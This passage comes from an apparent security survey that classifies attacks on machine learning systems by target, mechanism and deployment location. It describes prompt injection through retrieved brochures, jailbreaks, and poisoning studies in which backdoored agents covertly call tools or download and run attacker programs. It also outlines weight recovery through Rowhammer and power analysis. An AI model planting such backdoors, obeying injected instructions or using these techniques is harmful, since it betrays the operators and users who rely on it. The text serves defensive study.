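Instead of tampering with the training data, the attacker could publish a doctored model for the company to download. The algorithm would then be both the entry point and the affected component. Wei and colleagues report that Tencent demonstrated in 2020 how to produce a backdoor directly from a model file. The attacker could also break into the mail server and replace the model there, in which case the platform would be the entry point.

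All three attacks leave the company with a similar faulty model, so a scheme that recorded only the affected component would treat them as one. But checking training mail would stop only the first. Verifying the publisher's signature on the model file could stop the second if the attacker poses as a trusted publisher, and access control on the server could stop the third.

The entry component also limits how the company can look for the backdoor. Wei and colleagues describe activation clustering, which relies on poisoned examples activating a network's neurons differently from clean ones. The method needs the poisoned examples, so a company that only downloaded the finished model cannot use it.

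Another method looks for backdoors using only the model. For each label the model can assign, it computes the smallest change to the inputs that would push examples of all other classes into that label. A backdoor creates a shortcut, so one label needs a suspiciously small change. The method takes a lot of computation, and Wei and colleagues note that it does not suit backdoors with several target labels or a large trigger. A defender who has only a downloaded model is therefore in a weaker position than one who still has the training set, even though the attack affects the same component in both cases.

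### Bit flips and attacks that cross layers

An attacker can change a model's weights without accessing its data or files. A memory chip stores bits as electrical charges in tightly packed rows. In a Rowhammer attack, a program accesses certain rows so often that it flips bits in neighboring rows. A large model's weights usually sit in the memory of a graphics processor (GPU) while it runs, and flipping the bits that store them changes the model.

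The damage depends on which bit flips. Computers often store a weight in the standard 16-bit floating-point format, which has one bit for the sign, five for the exponent and ten for the fraction. In this format, the number 0.5 has the exponent bits 01110. Flipping the first of them gives 11110 and changes the weight to 32,768, which can outweigh everything else that feeds into the same calculation. Flipping the last bit of the fraction changes the weight from 0.5 to about 0.5005, which would probably make no visible difference.

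The procedure labels this attack "platform → algorithm" because the attacker first reaches the memory and, through it, alters the weights. Reloading a clean copy of the model repairs the weights, but the memory remains open to the same attack. Inspecting the training set or filtering the inputs would not help.

Other attacks on hardware get the same pair of labels. Breier and colleagues cite experiments in which researchers induced hardware faults to make a model misclassify its input, and one in which researchers recovered a model's parameters through a side channel, a physical trace of the computation such as its power consumption. The fault attacks violate integrity and the side-channel attack violates confidentiality, but both target hardware, so the target axis alone cannot separate them.

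A software flaw can produce the same kind of error. *Security for Machine Learning-based Software Systems* (2022) describes how Kim and colleagues investigated a memory flaw in a third-party library used with CNTK, Microsoft's machine learning toolkit. Exploiting the flaw made the system misclassify in a way the attacker had chosen. From the outside this would look like evasion, but training the model to resist altered inputs would not remove the flaw, which has to be fixed in the library.

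Banerjee and colleagues describe an attack chain that involves all three components. The attacker sends a prompt injection that exploits a bug in a software library, causing repeated access to memory next to the model's parameters. Through the Rowhammer effect, this access flips bits in the parameters, and the model then misclassifies objects and gives a wrong answer. The chain illustrates their broader argument that combining known weaknesses lets an attacker succeed with less access than any single attack would require. Rowhammer normally requires running a program on the victim's machine, but in this chain the attacker only needs to send a prompt.

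The procedure gives this chain the labels "data → algorithm", the same as a misspelled spam message. Both labels are correct, but they omit the library and the memory, where an engineer would want to intervene. For an attack that crosses layers, it is better to write out the path, "data → platform → algorithm", and name the asset at each step. The two labels then index the full description.

In longer chains, it can be unclear where one attack ends and the next begins. In Wang and Luan's examples, poisoning can make a model more vulnerable to membership inference, a successful extraction can help the attacker prepare adversarial inputs, and a backdoor can make a later extraction less effective. Howard and Longstaff's distinction between an attack and an incident helps to separate them. An attacker who steals a model and then uses the copy to design an evasion gains something of value from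 the first step, so it makes sense to record two attacks within one incident. But triggering a library bug in order to flip a bit gains the attacker nothing by itself, so the whole chain can count as one attack.

### Prompts and retrieved documents

Classifying attacks by target assumes that each asset belongs to one class, which is hard to maintain for language models. A prompt is both data and instruction, and a system prompt works much like a setting.

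Foundjem and colleagues classify a system's assets roughly by the form in which a computer stores them. They use data, software, storage, system and network levels, and their data level includes datasets, models and parameters, source code, libraries, passwords and cryptographic keys, all of which are files or strings of characters. Poisoned training examples, a stolen model and a tampered library therefore all involve the same class of asset, so the label doesn't help anyone choose a defence.

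It is more useful to classify an asset by its role, and for text the simplest test is who may write it in normal operation. Only the developer writes the system prompt, and it governs every conversation, so it belongs with the decision rule under "algorithm". A user's message is input data even if it is phrased as a command. An intruder who edits the system prompt on the server therefore carries out a "platform → algorithm" attack, while a user who uses messages to bypass the model's restrictions carries out a "data → algorithm" attack. Wang and Luan likewise put jailbreaks under "data → model", together with poisoning and harmful fine-tuning.

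The test is a convention, and some products don't fit it neatly. Many chatbots let users save instructions that apply to all their later conversations. Users write these instructions, so they count as data, but they act like a small system prompt. If an attacker plants a false instruction, the victim has to find and delete it, just as an operator would have to repair an altered setting.

The text of retrieved documents is data, but the database that holds them is software. Banerjee and colleagues treat the knowledge database as an asset in its own right and consider attacks on both its content and its availability. If an attacker disables it, the chatbot may answer from outdated information. Distinguishing the documents from the database is enough to classify most cases. For the brochure with hidden instructions, the entry component was data, because an employee filed it in the normal way.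 If the outsider had broken into the database and inserted the same brochure, the entry component would have been the platform.

The affected component depends on what the document does. If it contains only a false price and the chatbot repeats it, the model has worked as intended, because its job was to report what is in the company's documents. The fault is in the document store, and the attack is "data → data". If the document instead contains a hidden command to recommend one supplier, and the model follows it, the model has mishandled its input and the attack is "data → algorithm". In the case of the brochure that leaked confidential figures, the model also misbehaved, but the last asset harmed was the information in the conversation, so the affected component is data.

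Drawing this distinction requires some idea of what the model should have done. A false price and a hidden command are clear cases, but a supplier's brochure that merely calls its own products the best on the market is somewhere in between. Two people could reasonably disagree about whether a chatbot that repeats the claim has misbehaved, which makes the classification less repeatable than Howard and Longstaff asked for.

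### Is a stolen password an attack on machine learning?

Suppose an intruder obtains an administrator's password, logs in to a company's cloud account and downloads the weights of its model. The break-in doesn't depend on machine learning, and the intruder could have stolen payroll records the same way. Whether this counts as an attack on machine learning depends on whether the classification is based on the method or the asset.

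*AI Enabling Technologies* (2019) separates the two groups by method. It describes attacks specific to the AI pipeline, then notes that AI systems are also prone to other vulnerabilities, including supply-chain risks and data exfiltration. There is a practical case for this separation. Security teams already have procedures for stolen passwords, and a catalogue that included every ordinary breach of a company that owns a model would make it harder to find the attacks that need new defences.

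TC260 classifies attacks by the asset they target. It lists theft of parameters and structures under models and algorithms, regardless of how the attacker gained access. Banerjee and colleagues likewise count weights among a system's secret assets and include software flaws that expose them, such as insufficient access control and reads beyond the end of a memory buffer.

Published definitions don't settle whether stealing a model's weights counts as an attack on machine learning. The glossary that Tabassi and colleagues compiled defines an attack as an "[a]ction targeting a learning system to cause malfunction". Copying weights causes no malfunction, so the theft would not qualify. But the same document lists extraction through queries as an attack, and that causes no malfunction either. Foundjem and colleagues' comparison of traditional and machine learning threats doesn't resolve the question.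 It lists user credentials as part of the traditional attack surface and model extraction as a machine learning goal, so an intruder who uses credentials to copy a model fits both categories.

The better argument for including the theft is that it makes further attacks easier. Tabassi and colleagues explain that attackers who can only query a model may train a substitute on its answers and use that to craft inputs that fool the original. A thief who has the actual weights knows the model exactly and doesn't need a substitute. A company that limits queries to prevent extraction but protects its cloud account with a weak password is therefore still exposed to the faster attack. It may not notice this gap if its threat catalogue omits ordinary breaches.

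On the target axis, the theft with the stolen password is "platform → algorithm" and extraction through queries is "data → algorithm". An analyst who wants only the attacks that exploit learning can select those with at least one step that depends on how the model learns or computes. This works better than dropping every attack that enters through the platform, which would also remove Rowhammer, where the damage comes from how a network uses its weights. Using a stolen password doesn't depend on how the model learns or computes, so the analyst can leave the theft out of a study of new attack techniques, while the company keeps it in its list of threats to the model.

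## How the attack works: classification by mechanism

Evasion, training-data poisoning and model stealing by queries all got the label "data → algorithm" on the target axis, although they work differently. The mechanism axis separates them by the technical process that produces the effect. *Securing AI Systems*, a guide from the Japan AI Safety Institute, sorts attacks this way into eleven types, nine of which fit into four groups.

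| Group | What the attacker controls | What changes inside the system | What comes out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Changing inputs | An input to a finished model | Only the computation for that input | A wrong answer, or a slow and costly one |
| Changing what is learned | Some training data, or the training process | The model's parameters | A worse model, or one with a backdoor |
| Reading information out | Queries | Nothing | Facts about the training data, or a copy of the model |
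| Instructions hidden in content | Text that reaches a language model | The text from which the model computes its answer | Words or actions of the attacker's choosing |

### Changing inputs

To evade a classifier, an attacker looks for a small change to an input that makes the classifier's error as large as possible:

maximise L(h_θ(x + δ), y) over all δ with ‖δ‖ ≤ ε

Here h_θ is again the model with parameters θ, L is the loss, x is the original input and y is its true label. The change to the input is δ, its size is ‖δ‖, and ε is the largest size the attacker allows. The attacker adjusts the input to raise the loss while θ stays fixed, whereas training adjusts θ to lower the loss on fixed data.

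Suppose a spam filter uses three features, each scaled to lie between 0 and 1. It computes a score s = w · x + b with weights w = (1.5, −2.0, 0.5) and b = −0.2, and treats a message with a positive score as spam. A message with features x = (0.6, 0.2, 0.4) scores 0.9 − 0.4 + 0.2 − 0.2 = 0.5, so it goes to the junk folder. If the spammer can change each feature by at most ε = 0.15, the best choice is to lower the two features with positive weights and raise the one with a negative weight, which gives δ = (−0.15, 0.15, −0.15). The score falls by 0.15 × (1.5 + 2.0 + 0.5) = 0.6 to −0.1, and the filter delivers the message. Any ε above 0.5 / 4 = 0.125 would have been enough. The change also raises the commonly used logistic loss, log(1 + e^(−s)) for a spam message, from 0.47 to 0.74.

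The 4 in that last calculation is the sum of the weights' absolute values, which usually grows with the number of features. In a model with 1,000 features and an average absolute weight of 0.5, the sum is 500, so changing every feature by 0.002 can shift the score by 1. This may be why image classifiers, which use many thousands of pixel values, can fail after changes too small to see. In a well-known example cited in *Securing AI Systems*, a faint disturbance made a model classify a panda as a gibbon. The cause is still debated, however. In *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning*, Halder, Dey and Pehlevan (2026) mention this kind of linear behaviour as one of several proposed explanations. Another is that models rely on features that predict the label well but are easily disrupted.

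Close to any given input, a neural network often behaves roughly like a linear model, with the gradient of the loss with respect to the input acting as the weights. The attacker moves each feature a small step in the direction that raises the loss, recomputes the gradient and repeats. An attacker without access to the parameters can estimate the gradient from many queries or work on a substitute model. Spam is harder to adjust than pixels, because a spammer can't add 0.15 of a link to a message. The spammer has to find wording that produces the right features and still sells the product, and the condition ‖δ‖ ≤ ε captures this only crudely.

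The same search can also target a classifier's explanation of its decision. Some image classifiers produce a heat map showing which parts of the picture influenced the decision. *Securing AI Systems* describes altered images that change the heat map, so a person who checks it may see a convincing but false reason.

For attacks that waste computation, the attacker replaces the loss with a cost:

maximise C(h_θ, x) over all x in X

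C is the energy or time the model needs for input x, and X is the set of inputs the system accepts. Language models write their answers one token (a word or word fragment) at a time and perform another round of computation for each, so a short question that prompts a very long answer can take a lot of time or energy. According to *Securing AI Systems*, attackers may need only the ability to send queries. The guide suggests stopping any request that exceeds a time or energy limit, though this will also cut off some legitimate long requests. It also links wasted computation to tampering with the model itself, so inputs aren't necessarily the cause of a slow service.

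### Changing what is learned

Poisoning involves two nested optimisation problems:

choose D_p to maximise G(θ*), where θ* = argmin_θ Σ L(h_θ(x), y), summed over all (x, y) in D_c ∪ D_p

D_c is the clean training data and D_p is the attacker's contribution, which has to stay within some budget. The expression argmin_θ means the parameters that minimize the total loss, so θ* is the model the developer gets by training on both sets. G is the attacker's gain, for example the number of legitimate messages that a poisoned spam filter blocks. The attacker has to choose D_p before the developer trains the model, and the gain is known only after training. Testing one candidate D_p exactly therefore takes a whole training run, which is far too much computation for a large model. Attackers can instead test on a smaller model or use a shortcut. The dictionary attack on SpamBayes needed no search, because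 an attacker can tell from the filter's scoring formula which words to send.

Halder and colleagues derive what happens when poison makes up a small share ρ of the training data. Under certain smoothness conditions, the parameters move away from the clean solution θ₀ by approximately

θ_ρ − θ₀ ≈ −ρ H⁻¹ g

The vector g is the gradient of the loss on the poisoned data at θ₀, and it measures how strongly that loss changes as the clean model's parameters change. H is the curvature of the clean loss, which determines how quickly that loss rises as the parameters move away from θ₀. For example, if a model only estimates an average, the clean values average 0 and every poisoned value is 10, then poisoning 1% of the data moves the estimate to 0.1. With twice as much clean data and the same poison, the estimate moves about half as far.

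The theory also predicts that damage to the model's general quality grows with the square of ρ. When Halder and colleagues trained language models, they found that the damage followed ρ^a instead, where a was not a whole number and varied with model size and training length. They measured damage by perplexity, which is high when a model assigns low probability to a text. Either way, an attacker who wants to make a model worse in general has to supply a noticeable share of its training data.

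For a backdoor, the gain G has one part for inputs with the trigger and one for inputs without it:

G(θ) = Pr[h_θ(T(x)) = y_t] + λ · Pr[h_θ(x) = y]

T(x) is the input with the trigger added, y_t is the output the attacker wants, Pr is probability, and λ is the weight the attacker gives to staying hidden. Attackers often skip the optimisation and write examples in which the wanted behaviour follows the trigger. The trigger can be something ordinary. *Securing AI Systems* mentions a backdoor that makes a model label any picture containing both a bird and a person as a car.

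The guide treats data poisoning, model poisoning (tampering with the model or the training program) and adversarial fine-tuning (further training that removes a model's restrictions) as separate types. All three change the model's parameters. They differ mostly in their entry component, which the target axis already records. Bit flips in GPU memory also change parameters, but without any learning.

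### How many poisoned documents are enough

In the averaging example, an attacker facing ten times as much clean data needs ten times as much poison. Backdoors seem to work differently. In October 2025, researchers from Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute reported that whether a backdoor attack succeeds depends on the number of poisoned documents and hardly at all on their share of the training data.

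In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) trained 72 language models from scratch, with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion or 13 billion parameters. In the main runs, they trained each model on about 20 tokens per parameter, a common rule for using a computing budget well, so the largest model got over 20 times as much text as the smallest. They added 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents to each model's training text. They also trained the two smallest sizes on half and double the usual amount of text, and ran every combination three times.

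Each poisoned document began with up to 1,000 characters of ordinary text, followed by a fixed trigger and then 400 to 900 random tokens. A model with a working backdoor would write normally until the trigger appeared and then produce gibberish. To test for this, the researchers had the models continue 300 text excerpts with and without the trigger and compared the perplexity of the continuations. They counted the attack as successful if the trigger raised perplexity by more than 50.

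The attack failed at every model size with 100 documents but worked at every size with 250, raising perplexity by more than 200 by the end of training. Those 250 documents made up 0.0035% of the training tokens for the smallest model and 0.00016% for the largest. In Anthropic's published charts, the final increase was about 240 for the smallest model and roughly 400 to 500 for the others. With 500 documents, the curves for the four sizes mostly overlapped.

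A plausible explanation for why the share does not matter is that clean text contains nothing that contradicts the backdoor. In the averaging example, every clean value pulls the estimate back, but if the trigger never occurs in clean documents, nothing in them corrects what the model has learned to produce after it. Similarly, SpamBayes gives a word that has appeared only in spam a raw score of 1, no matter how much other mail it has been trained on. Souly and colleagues add that larger models can learn from fewer examples, which may offset the larger amount of clean text.

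They also tested a backdoor that makes a model switch from English to German. They resumed training Pythia, an open model with 6.9 billion parameters, and varied the share of poisoned examples from 0.1% to 5%. Again, the number of poisoned examples largely determined whether the attack succeeded. Putting many of them in the same batch (the group of examples used for one parameter update) made each less effective, perhaps because the model needs a certain number of separate updates to learn the behaviour.

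Fine-tuning gave similar results. When the researchers fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to comply with harmful requests after a trigger, increasing the training set from 1,000 to 100,000 examples made little difference. Over the same range of dataset sizes, GPT-3.5 Turbo needed 50 to 90 poisoned examples to switch to German more than 80% of the time. But the number depends on the training settings. With 1,000 examples in total, raising the learning rate, which sets how far each update moves the parameters, cut the number needed from 90 to 20.

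The study has clear limits. Gibberish is an easy behaviour to plant and does little harm, and Anthropic leaves open whether the pattern holds for models above 13 billion parameters or for more dangerous behaviours. Souly and colleagues didn't use realistic post-training, the later stages that turn a raw language model into an assistant. They simulated it for the language-switching backdoor by training the models to answer German questions in English. About 100 such examples brought the attack's success rate on GPT-3.5 Turbo below 30%, and the backdoor almost disappeared in Pythia. But this test favours the defender because it involves training directly against the planted behaviour, which a real developer would not know about. Anthropic also argues that an attacker's main difficulty is getting any text into a training set, and that someone who could guarantee the inclusion of one page could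 simply make that page longer.

Three studies from 2026 extend the result to other behaviours, although none repeats the original experiment. *SilentCall* (2026) fine-tuned a 4-billion-parameter model 161 times to plant a backdoor that makes an agent secretly call a tool. No run succeeded with fewer than 750 poisoned examples, even where those made up almost half of the data, and success became common from about 1,000. This supports measuring poisoning by the number of poisoned examples instead of their share of the data, but the amount of clean data varied only fourfold. Clean data also kept the backdoor hidden. When the training set had at least as many clean examples as poisoned ones, 31 of 36 backdoored models misfired on at most 2% of prompts without the trigger.

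*Homeopathic Learning* (2026) reports more mixed results. The planted behaviour was to answer "Michael" in German. With 500 poisoned examples, adding clean data weakened the effect once the average batch held less than one poisoned example. With 1,500, each run's peak rate of the behaviour stayed between 42% and 62%, even with 400,000 clean examples. The number of poisoned examples may therefore be decisive only when it is well above the minimum.

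Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, planted a more dangerous behaviour, meant to make an agent download and run an attacker's program when a file path contained a certain company's name. They trained models from scratch on 100 billion tokens, 0.1% of them poisoned, and turned the models into agents that operate a computer through typed commands. The largest agent, with 4 billion parameters, issued the malicious command at least once in 32 attempts on 92.7% of the test prompts, and the smallest, with 0.6 billion, did so on 13.1%. Clean post-training did not remove the backdoor, but this training did not target the planted behaviour, unlike the simulated post-training by Souly and colleagues.

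The poison worked best when it stated the rule in ordinary prose, as a technical note might. Sample conversations that demonstrated the behaviour reached only 3.2% in the same test. Hu and colleagues also tried much smaller amounts of poison with a different trigger, a rare string of characters. With 2,500 documents, ten times the number that was enough for gibberish, the agent issued the command on 1.4% of prompts in a single training run. The 250-document result is therefore weak evidence of how much poison a more complicated backdoor needs.

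### Reading information out

Membership inference is a test between two hypotheses about a record z: either the training set D contained it or it didn't. The attacker submits z, measures something about the response, such as the loss m, and computes the likelihood ratio

Λ = p(m | z ∈ D) / p(m | z ∉ D)

The numerator is the probability density of such a loss if z was in the training set, and the denominator is the density if it wasn't. If Λ exceeds a chosen threshold τ, the attacker concludes that z was a member. When both densities are known exactly, no other test based on m finds more members at the same rate of false alarms.

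The attacker has to estimate the loss distributions with and without z in the training set, usually with shadow models, which imitate the target. The attacker trains some with z and some without it, then compares their losses on z. Suppose the loss averages 0.2 in the first group and 0.9 in the second, with a bell-shaped distribution and a standard deviation of 0.3 in both. If the target model's loss on z is 0.3, the likelihood ratio Λ is about 7. Even then, if only one in a hundred of the records the attacker tests was in the training set, the probability that z was a member is only about 7%.

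Differential privacy is a defence that limits this ratio. The developer adds random noise during training so that including or leaving out any one record changes the probability of each possible result by at most a fixed factor. In the strict version, if that factor is 2, Λ cannot exceed 2, whatever the attacker measures. The noise usually makes the model less accurate.

*Securing AI Systems* groups membership inference with five related attacks on training data. In property inference, the attacker learns something about the data as a whole, such as the proportion of patients from one group. In model inversion, the attacker chooses a class the model can recognise, such as one person's face, and adjusts an input to maximise the model's confidence that it belongs to that class. The result can resemble the training data. Data extraction retrieves text that a language model has memorised. The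 attacker generates many passages with the model, then uses membership inference to pick out those that probably came from the training set.

Model extraction uses queries to build a copy:

θ̂ = argmin_θ′ Σ L(h_θ′(x_i), h_θ(x_i)), summed over i = 1, …, q

The attacker sends q inputs x_1 to x_q to the victim's model h_θ and records the outputs. They then train their own model h_θ′ to produce the same outputs, and θ̂ denotes the parameters of the trained copy. The formula is the same as for ordinary training, except that the victim's outputs replace the true labels.

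Four queries can recover the weights and b of the three-feature spam filter if it returns exact scores. The input (0, 0, 0) gives −0.2, which is b. The input (1, 0, 0) gives 1.3, so the first weight is 1.3 + 0.2 = 1.5, and two more queries reveal the other weights. If the filter returns only "spam" or "legitimate", each answer carries at most one bit, and the attacker has to approach the boundary between the two step by step. *Securing AI Systems* therefore recommends withholding scores that users don't need. An attacker can also recover parameters from physical signals such as power consumption.

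Knowledge distillation, in which developers train a small model on a large model's answers, works much like model extraction. *Securing AI Systems* distinguishes the two by intent and permission, and notes that many providers forbid distillation in their terms of service. The mechanism alone therefore doesn't show whether somebody is attacking the system.

### Instructions hidden in content

A language model computes each token of its answer from all the text in its context, including any instructions an attacker has inserted. These instructions don't change the model's parameters, and they normally affect its answers only while they remain in the conversation.

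The user is the attacker in direct prompt injection but often the victim in indirect prompt injection, as with the brochure that made a company chatbot leak confidential figures. The outsider who wrote the brochure couldn't see the conversation and didn't need an account.

Prompt injection resembles evasion, since both change the input to a finished model. Evasion exploits errors in the boundary a model has learned, while prompt injection exploits the model's intended ability to follow instructions in plain language. Prompt injection is hard to train away because a model that ignored all instructions in documents could not help a user who asks it to carry out the steps in a manual. *Securing AI Systems* lists several countermeasures, including filtering inputs and outputs, marking which parts of a prompt are trustworthy, and training models to resist malicious prompts.

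Some attacks fall between evasion and prompt injection. An attacker with access to a model's parameters can search for a string that makes the model obey, much as they would search for an altered image. The string may look like nonsense to a person. *Securing AI Systems* counts attacks that use a model's internal information as prompt injection, although the search method comes from evasion.

### Assigning a mechanism label

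The following questions assign most attacks to one of the four groups.

1. Did the attacker change the model's parameters through training or fine-tuning? If so, the attack belongs to "changing what is learned", even if it needs a trigger later.
2. If not, did the attacker use the model's answers to learn about its parameters or training data? That is "reading information out".
3. If not, did the attack work because the model followed text as an instruction? That is "instructions hidden in content".
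4. If not, did a crafted input cause a wrong or costly computation? That is "changing inputs".

The second question is the weakest because it sorts attacks by what the attacker learned, not by how the attack works. Model inversion uses the same kind of search as evasion, but they get different labels because the attacker wants the finished input in model inversion and the model's mistake in evasion. Someone who talks a chatbot into reciting its training data uses an instruction, which is the subject of the third question, but the second question is applied first and classifies the attack as data extraction. Labeling such an attack "instruction → data extraction" helps by recording both the mechanism and the result.

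Two of the eleven types in *Securing AI Systems* fit none of the groups. Rowhammer works through the memory chips. In code injection, the attacker hides a program in a model file, and it runs when somebody loads the file. Some common file formats allow this by design. The program would do the same harm whatever the model had learned, so "ordinary software attack" is a more informative label for code injection.

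### Names for processes and names for results

Many familiar attack names aren't enough to classify an attack by mechanism. Some refer to a process without specifying its result, while others refer to a result that several processes can produce.

| Name | Refers to | Leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Poisoning | Process: tampering with training | Whether the model gets worse, gains a backdoor or leaks data |
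| Prompt injection | Process: placing instructions in the model's input | Whether the attacker gets secrets, false answers or actions |
| Model extraction | Result: a copy of the model or part of it | Whether the attacker used queries, memory faults or physical signals |
| Jailbreak | Result: the model ignores its restrictions | Whether the attacker used a prompt, fine-tuning or a backdoor |
| Denial of service | Result: the service becomes unusable | Whether costly inputs or a tampered model caused it |

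Souly and colleagues describe a backdoor that makes a model produce gibberish, and call it a denial-of-service attack. The name describes the result correctly, but a defender who knew only the name might limit computing time, which would not help because the model produces gibberish at normal speed.

The same confusion affects comparisons between catalogues. *Securing AI Systems* matches its entry for Rowhammer with "model extraction" in the index by Vassilev and colleagues, presumably because memory faults can reveal a model's weights. "Rowhammer" describes the attacker's method, while "model extraction" describes what the attacker gains. The guide also criticises the index for listing "indirect prompt injection" and "misaligned outputs" separately, since it considers them the same attack described in terms of different objectives. Model poisoning has three identifiers in the index, depending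 on the goal and the type of system.

*Securing AI Systems* classifies attacks by technique and lists their impacts separately, because one technique can serve several purposes. It therefore prefers "prompt injection" to "jailbreak". According to the guide, the two terms "frequently denote the same attack", but only the first reflects the mechanism, while the second emphasises the result, getting past the safeguards. The guide makes exceptions where no established name describes the method.

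Others treat prompt injection and jailbreaking as different attacks. MITRE ATLAS, a catalogue of techniques used against AI systems, lists them separately. Under the definitions by Vassilev and colleagues, only prompt injection needs an application that joins texts together, and only a jailbreak needs a restriction to get around, so each can occur without the other. The brochure example is a prompt injection, but adding an image to an answer needn't break any rule set by the model's developer. A person who persuades a model with no system prompt to give a forbidden recipe has jailbroken it, although no application joined any texts together.

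The guide's table of impacts supports this second view. It lists adversarial fine-tuning as another way to bypass safeguards, and Souly and colleagues bypassed them with poisoned fine-tuning data and a trigger. If several mechanisms lead to a jailbreak, "jailbreak" cannot be a synonym for one of them. The guide is still right to keep the term off the mechanism axis. An incident report can list "prompt injection" as the mechanism and "safeguard bypass" as the result. If the bypass came from fine-tuning instead, only the mechanism entry changes, and the defender knows to check the training data rather than the prompts.

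## Where the system runs: classification by deployment location

A poisoned model contains the same backdoor in a data centre as on a phone, so its mechanism label is the same in both places. But the location affects who can open the model file, who can watch the queries and who can install a repaired version. The deployment-location axis is meant to capture these differences.

### Location, point of attack and stage

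Deployment location is easy to confuse with the point of attack (where the attacker acts) and the life-cycle stage (when the attacker acts). *Cyber Threat Intelligence for Artificial Intelligence Systems* (Krawczyk, Szczepkowski and colleagues, 2026) describes a taxonomy by Pispa and colleagues whose "vulnerability location" category has the values development, training and deployment, which are stages. It also cites a count of 500 attacks, with 53.6% at the model level, 35.2% at the data level and 11.2% at the deployment level. Models and data are components, while deployment is either a stage or a place, so the count can't be used to work out how many of the attacks were on phones.

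Suppose an attacker tries to plant a backdoor in a phone app's image classifier by publishing a doctored version of a library that the developers' training program loads. The table changes one thing about this attack at a time.

| Variation | Deployment location | Point of attack | Life-cycle stage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original attack | Phone | Supply chain | Training |
| The company serves the classifier from a cloud instead | Cloud service | Supply chain | Training |
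| The attacker breaks into the training server and edits the program there | Phone | Host machine | Training |
| The attacker doctors the tool that converts the finished model for phones | Phone | Supply chain | Deployment |

Each variation changes only one of the three labels, and all four attacks produce a backdoor. Some combinations of labels don't occur, however. Altering a physical scene works only on a system with a sensor, and an attacker who acts through the input channel usually does so while the system is in use.

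### Cloud services and an organisation's own servers

A cloud service normally lets an outsider only send inputs and read outputs. That is enough for model extraction by queries, membership inference, prompt injection and inputs that waste computation. Evasion is also possible, but the attacker has to estimate the model's gradient or train a substitute. Changing the weights requires breaking into the service. The usual damage is a copied model, leaked data or a slow service, and because all customers share one system, a single successful attack can affect all of them.

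Shared hardware and networks also expose systems to attack. *Physical Side-Channel Attacks on Edge LLMs* (Alhalawani, Acar and colleagues, 2026) cites an attack by Adiletta and Sunar that monitored a processor cache shared with the victim's language model and recovered up to 40% of English text. It also cites Whisper Leak, which lets someone listening on the network, even without an account with the service, infer the topic of a prompt from the size and timing of encrypted packets.

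A model on an organisation's own servers may have no public interface. Outsiders then can't query it, and the likelier attackers are employees, suppliers and intruders already in the network. Smith and Ingram (2025), in *Surveying the Operational Cybersecurity and Supply Chain Threat Landscape*, describe a supply-chain attack in late 2022 on users of PyTorch, a common machine learning framework. Someone uploaded a malicious package called torchtriton to the public index of Python software. It had the same name as a package that the nightly test versions of PyTorch needed, and the installer downloaded the public copy instead. The malicious package then sent usernames, environment variables and files from the user's home directory to the attacker.

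Smith and Ingram argue that an attacker with such access often finds ordinary intrusion methods more practical than calculating adversarial inputs. The damage resembles that of any network break-in, except that the intruder can also alter the model or flood its users with false alarms. The organisation has to install patches and watch for intrusions itself, some of which a cloud provider would otherwise do.

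### Phones and other devices in the attacker's hands

Someone who owns the phone on which a model runs can read its storage and memory, alter the app and try any number of inputs unobserved. This makes it easy to copy the model, calculate adversarial inputs from its weights and tamper with it. The usual damage is a stolen model. Harming other users is harder, because changing the model on one phone does not affect the copies on other phones.

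In *Protecting On-Device AI Inference*, Tsiatsikas, Fakis and colleagues (2026) reviewed research on models that run on phones and similar devices. They searched the Scopus database for peer-reviewed papers from 2019 to 2025, found 260, and kept the 61 that met their criteria, which included having an experimental evaluation. Of these, 17 present attacks and 44 present defences. In their introduction, they give the number kept as 71.

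| Category | Attack papers | Reported range | What the percentages measure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Physical | 2 | 97.2–100% | Accuracy in recovering a network's architecture from timing |
| Intellectual property | 4 | 33.83–99% | Models extracted from apps or rebuilt from compiled code |
| Adversarial | 6 | 10.23–99.12% | Attempts that fool the model |
| Data privacy | 2 | 92–93% | Accuracy and recall of membership inference |
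| Integrity | 2 | 20–93.5% | Mixed, including triggers recognised and apps compromised |
| Availability | 1 | 14–21% | Extra battery consumption |

These ranges can't show which kind of attack works best, because a 21% increase in battery use and a 21% success rate measure different things. Some of the numbers also seem out of place. The 10.23% for adversarial attacks is a baseline from a paper that the review classifies under intellectual property. The 92% for membership inference comes from federated learning, in which many devices train a model together, although the review's criteria exclude such work.

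Of the 44 defence papers, 27 are about protecting intellectual property. None of the 44 explicitly addresses adversarial inputs or availability, though adversarial inputs are the most common subject of the attack papers.

The largest study in the review covered more than 200,000 Android apps and extracted about 16,500 models. Taking files from the app packages worked for 48.81% of all models but only 33.83% of unique ones, presumably because models shared by many apps are often unprotected. Reading models from memory or physical signals worked in the laboratory but often failed on real apps.

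Encryption gives an app's model limited protection, because the app has to decrypt the model before using it. *Mind Your Weight(s)* (2020) reports extracting models from 18 of the 29 apps tested while their machine learning functions were running. (The paper gives this as 66%, but 18 of 29 is 62%.) Other apps used the same models with the same protection, which brought the number affected to 347. Decrypted models could stay in memory for a long time because the apps didn't erase them before freeing the memory.

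Tampering is also feasible. In the DeepPayload study, which Tsiatsikas and colleagues include, researchers added backdoors to the compiled models in 54 of 116 Android apps without retraining the models. To harm other people, an attacker would then have to get them to install the altered app, for instance through an unofficial app store.

Some attacks depend on moving the model to a small device. Developers often shrink a model by storing its weights as 8-bit integers instead of 32-bit floating-point numbers. Smith and Ingram cite work in which side effects of this conversion activate malicious behaviour, so tests of the original model on a server could miss it.

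### Power and electromagnetic signals

An attacker who can get close to a chip can measure its power consumption or electromagnetic signals, which can reveal the architecture of the model running on it. According to *Securing Deep Learning Hardware* (2026), convolution layers produce repeating patterns and the activation function ReLU produces sharp spikes, so an attacker can identify the layers and, in simple models, count them. Chips that perform many calculations in parallel make counting harder.

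Recovering the weights takes a statistical method, correlation power analysis, which works in four steps.

1. Run the model on many known inputs and record a trace, meaning a series of measurements, for each.
2. Take one unknown weight w_i and list its possible values. For each value, calculate the running sum z_(i+1) = w_i · x_i + z_i that the chip would have to store, where x_i is the input to that weight and z_i is the sum so far.
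3. Count how many bits change when the new sum overwrites the old one, since changing more bits takes more power.
4. Keep the value whose predicted bit changes correlate best with the measurements, and go on to the next weight.

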